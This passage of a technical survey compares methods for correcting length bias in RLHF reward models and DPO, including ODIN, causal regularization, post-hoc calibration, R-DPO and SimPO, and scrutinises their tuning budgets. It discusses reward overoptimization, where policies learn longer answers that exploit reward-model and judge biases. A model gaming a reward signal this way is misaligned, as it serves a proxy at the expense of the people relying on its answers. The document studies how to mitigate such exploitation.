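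Singhal and colleagues tried to achieve the last of these by balancing the preference data, so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. This worked on one of three datasets, Stack, where the resulting policy beat standard PPO 57 per cent of the time with answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy lost to standard PPO.

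### ODIN: a separate output for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model's training instead of its data. The reward model has two output heads on a shared network, one for a quality score r_Q and one for a length score r_L, and is trained with three losses.

The ranking loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two heads together must predict which answer people preferred. The length loss pushes all the information about length into one head:

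loss_L = | ρ(r_Q, L) | − ρ(r_L, L)

Each ρ is a Pearson correlation over the answers in a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors, which is zero when the heads use unrelated features of the shared network. A quality head with all-zero weights would easily satisfy both extra losses, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weights.

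The full loss adds the three losses, with a weight of 1 on each of the two extra ones. Chen and colleagues say they did not tune these weights much. During reinforcement learning, they discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

On held-out preference data, the quality head was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model (69.2 per cent against 70.1), and its correlation with length fell to about zero. The near-zero correlation somewhat overstates the reduction in length bias. The quality head ranked pairs correctly 82.4 per cent of the time when the preferred answer was longer (86.8 for the ordinary model) and 45.4 per cent when it was shorter (39.3 for the ordinary model). Since the preferred answer was longer in 66 per cent of pairs, the quality head must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, down from 78 for the ordinary model. This preference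 probably remains because the length loss measures correlation over a batch that mixes many prompts. A reward model can show no correlation over the batch and still score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher, which is the comparison that matters for the policy.

### Comparing policies at equal length

Chen and colleagues trained policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset. They judged each policy with GPT-4 on 300 prompts, with Vicuna's own answers as the opponent, and reported a win score:

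win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts

A policy that wins 150 prompts, loses 100 and ties 50 has a win score of 66.7. When there are no ties, a win rate of 55 per cent becomes a win score of 60, so differences in win score are twice as large as differences in win rate.

They then plotted every policy's win score against its average answer length and compared the highest score each method reached at each length. This works like the gold-KL frontier, with length in place of KL distance. It removes most of the benefit a method could get from GPT-4's bias towards long answers, and unlike a length-controlled win rate, it needs no regression.

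The ordinary reward model got a large tuning budget. For PPO, Chen and colleagues searched the settings below.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | Larger values kept answers shorter but lowered the win score. With reward clipping, β made little difference near the SFT model's length. |
| PPO clip range | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Without reward clipping, smaller values raised the upper edge by about 2.5 points. With it, 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2. |
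| Answers collected per round | 32, 64, 256 | Larger batches tended to give longer answers and no better scores. |
| Reward clipping | none, 2, 4 | Some thresholds beat no clipping, but finding them took tuning. |
| Learning rate | 0.5, 1 and 2 millionths | Varied in every sweep. |

The PPO clip range limits the size of each update. Reward clipping cuts off scores above or below a threshold so that a policy can't gain from extreme ones. The batch size matters because training on many answers from a slightly older policy made reward exploitation more likely, although it was supposed to make it less likely.

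The full grid has 324 combinations, though Chen and colleagues did not finish every run at the lowest β. One run took about 11 hours on eight high-end GPUs, so the whole grid would take one such machine about five months. They also trained with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that scores each answer relative to the policy's single most likely answer, so it needs no second network to estimate the expected score. ReMax has few settings, and the β values and learning rates they list make 17 distinct combinations before any reward clipping or length penalty.

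ODIN treats the length penalty's coefficient α as a free constant because the slope of reward against length changes as the policy's answers change. The paper tests four values for PPO, from 0.00005 to 0.001 per token, and six for ReMax, from 0.000001 to 0.001. The penalty raised the upper edge of the score-versus-length plot for both algorithms, so comparing ODIN only with the ordinary reward model would have overstated its advantage.

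### How strong is ODIN's lead?

The tuned baselines pooled the runs with reward clipping and the length penalty, so they had a larger search space and used more compute than ODIN. ODIN's best scores were still higher for both algorithms at average lengths of 210 tokens or more. The SFT model's answers averaged 220 tokens, so ODIN led at the lengths a developer would normally want.

The baselines were tuned over a larger grid, which strengthens this result because it gave them more chances of a lucky score. With 300 prompts, a single win score has a standard error of up to about 6 points. Chen and colleagues also evaluated three checkpoints from each run (step 500, the last step and the one with the highest proxy reward), which gave the baselines some early stopping.

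The direct comparison with the length penalty is a little harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the length penalty than with other methods because compute was limited. To compensate, they kept only the runs of each method whose other settings matched the length-penalty runs. They tried several values of α at each of those settings, so the penalty had more runs in the matched set than the other methods did. ODIN again had the higher edge, but the comparison covers only part of the grid, and a combination of α and β outside that part could have done better.

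A small human study also favored ODIN. Chen and colleagues chose the best policies with average lengths near 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Eight college students then rated answers from ODIN and from the ordinary reward model with a length penalty, on 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN at all three lengths, by a margin that grew with length. With 60 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the consistent preference is stronger evidence than any one margin. The guidelines also told the raters to value brevity, and longer answers break that rule more often.

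The test meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison set out earlier: both reward models learned from the same data, the researchers swept β and gave the baseline the larger budget, and they included the simplest remedy for length bias. But they picked the best runs using the same GPT-4 scores they reported, and they used one dataset, one judge and one 7-billion-parameter starting model. ODIN probably beats a tuned length penalty in this setting. Chen and colleagues show the lead as a gap between plotted curves, so its size is hard to compare with gains elsewhere.

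### Causal rewards and a matched budget

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on counterfactual invariance, an idea from causal inference. A reward model is invariant to length if changing only an answer's length would not change its score. This can't be observed directly, because a 100-token answer has no 50-token version that is identical in every other way. But invariance implies that the reward is statistically independent of length, which can be tested.

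To enforce this, they sort the training answers into bins by length and compare the reward model's outputs across bins. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same. The training loss becomes

ranking loss + λ × (sum of the MMD over all pairs of bins)

Unlike a correlation, the MMD also detects differences in spread and shape. For example, if long answers got either very high or very low scores, their average could match that of short answers and the correlation could be zero, but the MMD would still be nonzero.

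The unconditional version requires that length not predict the score across all answers. The conditional version requires this only within the preferred answers and within the rejected answers. It is gentler in principle, since preferred answers can be longer on average and still score higher than rejected ones.

The length experiment used Llama 3 8B and data from AlpacaFarm, a simulated preference-training environment. Its budgets are unusually well matched.

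| Setting | Ordinary reward model with length penalty | Conditional causal reward model |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficients | 4 (0.003 to 0.1) | the same 4 |
| Learning rates | 2 | 1 |
| Length-penalty coefficients | 7, including 0 | none |
| Numbers of length bins | none | 3 |
| Values of λ | none | 5 |
| Policies trained | 56 | 60 |

Wang and colleagues plotted win score against length, as Chen and colleagues had, and both causal versions lay above the simple length penalty, in the smoothed averages and at the upper edge. This is the closest thing to an equal-budget test in the literature on length bias, but the budgets are similar only in the number of policies. All 56 baseline policies could share one reward model, while the 60 causal policies needed 15, one for each combination of bins and λ. Again, the result appears as plotted curves, from one starting model and one dataset.

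The method also applies to faults unrelated to length, but the tests on those faults used a weaker baseline. In one, Wang and colleagues built a dataset where 80 per cent of the preferred answers opened with "Yes, you are right." They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.7 per cent with an ordinary reward model, 62.6 per cent with the unconditional version of the regularizer and 19.8 per cent with the conditional one. The experiment did not include the equivalent of a length penalty, which would subtract a constant from the reward of any answer containing the phrase. The test shows that the regularizer works on an artificial fault known in advance, but this simple penalty might have worked as well.

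### Correcting the scores after training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that, over a general set of prompts, the average true reward is the same at every length. The average score at a given length then estimates the bias at that length, and subtracting that average from a response's score gives an estimate of its true reward.

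The simplest version averages the scores of all answers of similar length. Their preferred version uses locally weighted regression, which works as follows.

1. For an answer of a given length, take the nearest third of the scored answers by length.
2. Give close neighbours a large weight and distant ones a small weight.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores and read off its value at the answer's length.
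4. Reduce the weight of any answer far from its fitted value, and refit. Three such rounds limit the influence of outliers.
5. Subtract the fitted value from the answer's score.

If 1,000-character answers average a score of 2 and 2,000-character answers average 3, subtracting these averages turns a short answer's 2.5 into +0.5 and a long answer's 2.8 into −0.2, so the short answer now ranks higher. The calculation takes about 30 seconds on a single processor for 300,000 answers and needs no further training.

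Huang and colleagues first tested the corrections on 33 public reward models using RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs that measures how often a reward model ranks the better answer higher. They compared the corrections with a length penalty of α = 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work that they used for every model. The penalty alone gave a notable improvement. Local regression alone raised the average RewardBench score by 2.93 points, and regression on top of the penalty raised it by 3.11. The worst result for either was a loss of about 1 point.

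These gains are weak evidence of how well a trained policy would perform. Always picking the shorter answer is right 60 per cent of the time on RewardBench and about 90 per cent of the time on its subset of hard chat questions, so any correction that favours shorter answers will tend to raise the score, whether or not it recovers quality. Huang and colleagues found the largest average gain when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which makes the reward model score short answers too highly. This overcorrection helps on RewardBench because of how its pairs were chosen, but it could hurt a policy trained on the same scores.

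The fixed penalty was also at a disadvantage that a sweep would have removed, because reward models score on very different scales. A penalty of 0.001 per character can be large for one model and negligible for another. Across the 33 models, the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length was 0.29 before correction, 0.21 with the penalty and 0.02 with local regression. The penalty had no effect on most reward models derived from DPO, whose scores are large. Its effect also depends on how much the answers differ in length. When Huang and colleagues used the reward models to rank 184 chat models, the answers in each comparison differed more in length than those in RewardBench, and the same penalty worsened one reward model's ranking and did not improve another's.

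### What was left after training a policy

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train policies with DPO. Each starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt formed a preference pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two combinations of starting model and reward model.

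| Starting model and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B with FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |

The length penalty gained 7.4 points for Llama and 4.7 for Gemma, compared with 9.5 and 6.8 for local regression. The penalty achieved 78 and 69 per cent of regression's gains, even though nobody had tuned its coefficient for these models. Regression led by 2.1 points on both models. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so either lead could be noise, although getting the same lead on both models is mild evidence of a real difference.

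Tuning α for each reward model would probably narrow the gap further. Huang and colleagues took their DPO settings from an earlier paper and did not sweep β, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stricter KL constraint would have recovered some of the loss from the original scores. Local regression has a practical advantage because it adjusts to each reward model's scale. With the same default settings for every reward model, it matched or beat a length penalty that a developer would have to tune.

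Length debiasing may not work on every kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that the assumption that quality and length are unrelated fails if, say, every prompt asks for brevity. A plain length penalty has a related weakness, because it applies the same penalty per token to a summary and an essay.

### Is the length bias a straight line?

A simple length penalty removes length bias only if the bias grows at a constant rate as answers get longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found instead that the reward rose steeply with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest.

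Their method learns this curve. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. They then train a small second network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. Finally, they alternate between training the two networks in blocks of eight steps. The small network updates its estimate of the bias, and the reward model trains on the preference data with a second loss that pushes its scores to be uncorrelated with the small network's predictions.

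No single linear penalty can fully correct a length bias that levels off. Suppose each token adds 0.01 points of bias up to 200 tokens, and additional tokens add none. A penalty of α = 0.01 per token corrects answers under 200 tokens exactly but undervalues a 400-token answer by 2 points. Lowering α to 0.005 corrects the 400-token answer but leaves a 200-token answer overvalued by 1 point. If a policy's answers to most prompts fall in a narrow band of lengths, however, the bias curve is nearly straight within that band and a swept α can match its slope. A fitted curve should therefore have the greatest advantage when one policy has to write both very short and very long answers.

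Zhao and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary reward model, ODIN and a length penalty with a fixed coefficient, starting from models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. They report that the debiased reward model improved length-controlled win rates and made answers less verbose. Its overall accuracy on preference data dropped slightly, because the preferred answer was the longer one in 58 per cent of the test pairs, and a length-biased model gets many of those right by favouring length.

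They tested DPO and best-of-n sampling with n = 8, avoiding PPO because of its cost and sensitivity to settings. Every method used the same DPO settings, including β = 0.1. By the formula in the first section, best-of-8 moves only about 1.2 nats from the SFT model, whereas the best-of-n runs in Gao and colleagues' synthetic test went as far as 10. Neither a linear length penalty nor an uncorrected reward model is likely to go far wrong over so short a distance. These tests can show that the method ranks ordinary answers better, but they barely test whether it holds up against a policy optimized hard enough to exploit its remaining errors.

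## Do length corrections to DPO beat a tuned DPO?

DPO has no separate reward model to debias, so researchers correct its length bias in the loss. Length-regularized DPO (R-DPO) adds a term proportional to the difference in length between the two answers. SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token. R-DPO clearly beats plain DPO when both write answers of the same length, but on newer models it beat DPO with a swept β by less than a point on average. SimPO's published lead over DPO is 4 to 6 points, but SimPO had up to four times DPO's tuning budget. On one benchmark, the lead was much smaller when another group searched lower values of β for DPO.

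### Why DPO lengthens answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones in two datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. Those differences are only 5 and 8 per cent, yet plain DPO policies trained on the data wrote answers about twice as long.

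A small preference for longer answers can grow this much because DPO divides the reward difference by β. Suppose the long answer wins in 60 per cent of pairs and the answers differ in no other way. The Bradley–Terry model fits a 60:40 split with a reward difference of log 1.5, or 0.405. The policy that fits this reward, like the penalized policies in the third section, multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.405/β). That factor is 2.25 at β = 0.5, about 58 at β = 0.1 and over 3,000 at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues found longer answers at smaller β.

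The policy can reach such a factor with tiny changes because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If the answers have 200 and 50 tokens, raising every token's log-probability by 0.027 nats gives the long answer 4.05 nats more than the short one, which is the factor of 58. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) describes the result as overestimated rewards for long preferred answers and underestimated rewards for short ones.

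Ordinary validation might miss DPO's length bias. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between DPO's implicit reward and length on answers from the dataset, but on answers the trained policies generated, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in that reward. Learned reward models have the same problem.

### The two corrections on one pair of answers

Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and then repeat DPO's derivation. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss becomes

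−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where σ is the logistic function. The added term is positive when the preferred answer is longer, which can look like the wrong sign. It credits part of the preference to length in advance, so the policy has less left to learn from that pair.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the log-ratio with length normalization and add a margin γ by which the preferred answer must win:

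−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

SimPO's loss does not use the SFT model, which saves memory and time. Without the SFT model, β only scales the reward and no longer sets the strength of a KL penalty, so SimPO's usual β of 2 to 2.5 is not comparable with DPO's.

For example, suppose training has raised every token's log-probability from −1.00 to −0.98 in both a 200-token answer and a 50-token answer. This change doesn't indicate which answer is better. Each loss weights the pair's update by one minus the probability it assigns to the correct ranking.

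| Loss | Weight if the long answer is preferred | Weight if the short answer is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| R-DPO (β = 0.1, α = 0.01) | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In plain DPO, the uniform change favors the long answer, giving a logit of +0.3 when the long answer is preferred and −0.3 when the short one is. R-DPO gives pairs with a short winner six times the weight of pairs with a long winner. In SimPO the uniform change cancels, and both kinds of pair keep a large weight until the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is higher by γ/β, here 0.5 nats.

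The last row shows why SimPO needs the normalization. Without it, the summed log-probabilities are −196 and −49, so the long answer starts with a much lower score. If the long answer is preferred, the loss produces a large gradient that raises its probability. If it is rejected, the gradient is close to zero, so the policy learns almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer won.

### R-DPO at equal length

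Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH and TL;DR at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with and without the length term. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's preferred ones on 256 prompts. At a given β, the length term made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the win rate understates how well the shorter answers did.

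Plain DPO can also produce short answers if β is large, so comparing it with R-DPO at the same length is a more demanding test. R-DPO with a small β produced answers about as long as those from plain DPO at β = 0.5, and its win rate was higher by close to 20 per cent on HH and 15 per cent on TL;DR. R-DPO also moved further from the SFT model in KL distance. Plain DPO's strict KL penalty had shortened its answers but also blocked useful changes.

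Stopping early doesn't give plain DPO the same combination of length and quality either. In a two-pass run on HH at β = 0.1, its win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, but by then its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. R-DPO improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL distance. Park and colleagues compare the two at the end of training, so part of the difference in win rate may come from running plain DPO past its peak. That doesn't explain the difference in length, since plain DPO's answers were already long at the peak.

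A smaller learning rate also looks unpromising, although the evidence is thinner. Park and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. In the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Llama models, DPO's performance got consistently worse as the learning rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7, so slowing training down would probably reduce quality, though it might still shorten answers.

The advantage at equal length matters less when β is well chosen. Meng and colleagues tuned DPO, R-DPO and SimPO on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the "base" setups, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In the "instruct" setups, they started from a released chat model, had it write five answers to each prompt, and paired the answers a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

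| Setup | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SimPO's answer length relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | +26% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | +21% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | +13% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | −3% |

Compared with DPO, R-DPO changed the win rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 points and shortened answers by 1 to 10 per cent. The standard deviations of these win rates are about 1 to 1.4 points, so only the gain on Mistral base stands out. R-DPO's results were also selected from more settings than DPO's.

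### What length normalization contributes to SimPO

SimPO scored higher than DPO in all four setups, but its answers were longer in three of them. Its gain therefore doesn't come from shorter answers, and the length-controlled win rate has to remove the benefit of the extra length.

Removing length normalization cut SimPO's win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent on Mistral base and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent on Mistral instruct, below plain DPO in both cases. Without normalization, the policy generated long, repetitive text. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

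This ablation shows that a loss with no reference model needs length normalization. It is weaker evidence about DPO, which already cancels much of the length effect by dividing by the SFT model's probability. Meng and colleagues therefore also added normalization to DPO. On Mistral base, this raised DPO from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent, almost level with SimPO. On Mistral instruct, it lowered DPO from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent. They attribute the difference to the data, because the preferred answers were strongly biased towards length in the base setup but about as long as the rejected ones in the instruct setup. Dividing by length also rescales the reward, so a poorly chosen β could account for some of the drop.

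SimPO's gain over DPO also depends on its margin, γ. With γ = 0, SimPO scored 16.8 per cent on Mistral base, only 1.7 points above DPO. Adding a margin to DPO did not improve its score on Mistral base and lowered it by 3.8 points on Mistral instruct.

### How many settings did each side get?

Meng and colleagues tuned every method and warn that earlier work may have reported weak baselines. They searched the batch size and number of passes in preliminary runs, then fixed both for all methods. The remaining tuning was unequal across methods, and the table lists the number of combinations in each search range.

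| Comparison | Settings for the new loss | Settings for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| R-DPO, Park and colleagues | 3 β × 2 α × 1 learning rate = 6 | 3 β × 1 learning rate = 3 |
| R-DPO, Meng and colleagues | 3 β × 4 α × 4 learning rates = 48 | 3 β × 4 learning rates = 12 |
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | 2 β × 6 γ × 4 learning rates = 48 | 3 β × 4 learning rates = 12 |
| SimPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues (Llama 3.1 8B) | 7 β × 1 learning rate = 7 | 6 β × 3 learning rates = 18 |

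By the calculation in the second section, the best of 48 equally good settings beats the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation across settings is 3 points, trying the extra settings adds about 1.8 points, compared with SimPO's average lead of 5. It would explain the whole lead only if the standard deviation were about 8 points.

SimPO's score can depend heavily on the learning rate. When Meng and colleagues continued training Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, SimPO scored 38.8 per cent at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 53.7 per cent at 1 × 10⁻⁶. That 15-point difference is nearly three times SimPO's 5.5-point lead over DPO on the same data. The higher learning rate also cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9 to 57.4 per cent. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO scored between 71.0 and 72.4 per cent at all three learning rates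 tried, against 67.8 per cent for DPO. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts scored without a length correction, the two methods were about level on that model (59.1 against 58.9 per cent).

The lower limit of the β search for DPO is a more serious weakness. Meng and colleagues tried β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and noted that smaller values could improve the win rate on Mistral base. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched down to 0.001 and found DPO's best β at 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, both below the earlier range.

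With that wider search, SimPO led DPO on Arena-Hard by 2.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B (21.5 against 19.0 per cent), and the confidence intervals overlapped. Meng and colleagues reported a 7.5-point lead on Llama 3 8B base, using the same datasets for both training stages, and SimPO's Arena-Hard answers were 25 per cent longer than DPO's. The starting models differ, so we can't attribute the whole drop to β. SimPO was also tuned less thoroughly in the later test, with one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β. DPO's best learning rate was the highest one tried. On TL;DR summaries, the two methods tied at 91.6 and 91.2 per cent.

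### Overcorrection and balanced data

Adding a length term to the DPO loss can overcorrect for length. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset with human preference labels, using models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and three seeds. Plain DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens on the smaller model and 68 on the larger. R-DPO, which adds a length term, removed 77 to 89 per cent of the increase, but on held-out pairs it preferred the shorter answer, whereas DPO had preferred the longer one.

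The 60:40 example shows how easily this happens. With answers of 200 and 50 tokens, α = 0.0027 cancels the length bias exactly, but at α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 the loss drives the odds of the long answer down by a factor of more than 50,000. The right α depends on the dataset, and a smaller one might have brought R-DPO closer to neutral on MultiPref. The quality scores don't show which method was best, because at 8 billion parameters the judge ranked the methods in order of answer length.

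Other corrections have mixed records. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens by sampling at random from the longer answer. They report improvements of 5 to 12 per cent over DPO, but in the *BA-DPO* tests SamPO added more length than plain DPO did, by 38 per cent on the smaller model and 7 per cent on the larger. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter than existing algorithms produce. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which promotes a rival method, found that R-DPO and a length penalty both shortened answers only a little when applied to iterative DPO, which trains over several rounds.

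Developers could instead balance the preference pairs by length, as Singhal and colleagues did for reward models. In the simple example, a 50:50 split makes the fitted reward difference zero, so plain DPO does not favour length at any β. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances pairs by sampling separately from those with longer and shorter winners, but it uses them to train reward models and also adds a length penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another data-side method, which teaches the model to write to a requested length by adding length instructions to the prompts.

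The closest evidence for DPO is the Mistral instruct setup, where the answers in each pair already had similar lengths and normalization made DPO worse. SimPO still led by 5.3 points there, so balanced data may remove the need for a length correction without closing the whole gap. None of these studies trained plain DPO with a swept β on pairs deliberately balanced for length, although this approach would need no new loss or extra coefficient.

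## Do other variants of DPO beat a tuned DPO?

No variant reliably beats DPO once researchers tune β and the learning rate for every method. In the broadest sweep, SimPO and ORPO led DPO by about 2 points on a chat benchmark, within the noise, and neither beat it on math problems. Four variants that score each answer on its own did worse than DPO on most tests. One method that combines several changes beat a tuned DPO by 8 points, but on a benchmark that its developers also used to choose settings. Variants designed specifically to prevent overoptimization have the least evidence.

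### How DPO overoptimizes without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy's answers still get worse when training takes it too far from the SFT model. In the 2024 scaling study described in the first section, Rafailov and colleagues found this pattern with the DPO, SLiC and IPO losses, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries.

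All three losses depend on the same margin:

m = β ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)] )

DPO minimizes −log σ(m), SLiC minimizes max(0, 1 − m) and IPO minimizes (m − 1)². The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin to widen.

| Current margin m | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |

DPO keeps weakly increasing the margin however large it gets, SLiC stops once the margin passes 1, and IPO reduces the margin when it is above 1. IPO moved less far from the SFT model at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, while DPO and SLiC performed similarly to each other. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than larger models at the same β and began to overoptimize almost at once, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

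These runs used one learning rate, and each win rate comes from 256 test prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points. The runs show that IPO is more forgiving than DPO, but they don't show that its best result is higher.

The cause differs from PPO's, because DPO's loss covers only the answers in the preference data. Suppose the SFT model gives three answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and annotators compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. The loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. A policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 therefore has the same loss as the SFT model, although its KL divergence from that model is 1.1 nats and it mostly gives an answer that nobody rated. PPO would sample that answer often and apply the KL penalty to it.

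Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to answers outside the data. They also trained a small network on a toy problem with one preference pair, and all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

Within each model size, neither the policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs nor its loss had a clear relationship with its win rate, so a developer can't use these measures to find the peak and has to compare generated answers to tune β. Adding the length term from R-DPO to the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not stop the decline either, and may have worsened it.

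### Putting eight losses in one framework

DPO variants differ in their training stages and coefficients as well as their losses, so published comparisons often change several things at once. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses using the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, and included a β coefficient in each loss.

This required changing ORPO and ASFT. Both score an answer by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In their original form, they imitate good answers and learn preferences in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues showed algebraically that the preference part of each loss already contains an imitation term, so the separate imitation term might be redundant.

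On Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback data, applying only the preference part after a separate supervised stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent, about the same as DPO's 23.4. The same change raised ASFT's win rate only from 14.5 to 16.4. Tuning for the single-stage versions covered 24 combinations of learning rate, loss weight and number of passes over the data, compared with three learning rates for the two-stage versions, so lack of tuning doesn't explain the single-stage versions' lower scores.

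Tuning β also improved both losses, as the second section described. ORPO ended level with DPO, but ASFT still trailed it.

In the main sweep, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested every β value for each method at learning rates of 3, 5, 7 and 10 × 10⁻⁷. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they used only the three highest rates for DPO and IPO and a single rate for SimPO. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days.

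The table gives the chat search for that model and its win rates on Arena-Hard. It then gives average accuracy on math problems for Qwen 2.5 models, which had their own searches. The first four losses compare the two answers in a pair, and the last four score each answer separately.

| Loss | β range, chat | Settings tried, chat | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
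| DPO | 0.001–0.1 | 18 | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 0.0007–0.1 | 18 | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 0.05–5 | 7 | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 0.05–2 | 24 | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 0.001–0.2 | 28 | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 0.0001–0.05 | 36 | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00005–0.003 | 24 | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 0.05–2 | 24 | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

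The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about ±1.5 to 2 points, so the first four losses are hard to tell apart. On TL;DR summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, every method except ASFT won 90 to 93 per cent of comparisons.

For the math tests, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on about 53,000 preference pairs and averaged accuracy over six problem sets, from grade-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem has a checkable answer, so they used no model judge. They averaged results over four seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. DPO had the highest average at 7 billion parameters and tied with ORPO at 14 billion. SimPO trailed despite a wider hyperparameter search that also covered its margin. However, its best β was 20, the highest value tried, so a still wider search might have improved its results.

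DPO's best β varied 33-fold across the six combinations of model and task, from 0.003 for Llama 8B on chat data to 0.1 for Qwen 7B on math. The best β for summaries was 0.05. This variation supports the second section's warning about copied coefficients.

### Why do losses that compare the two answers do better?

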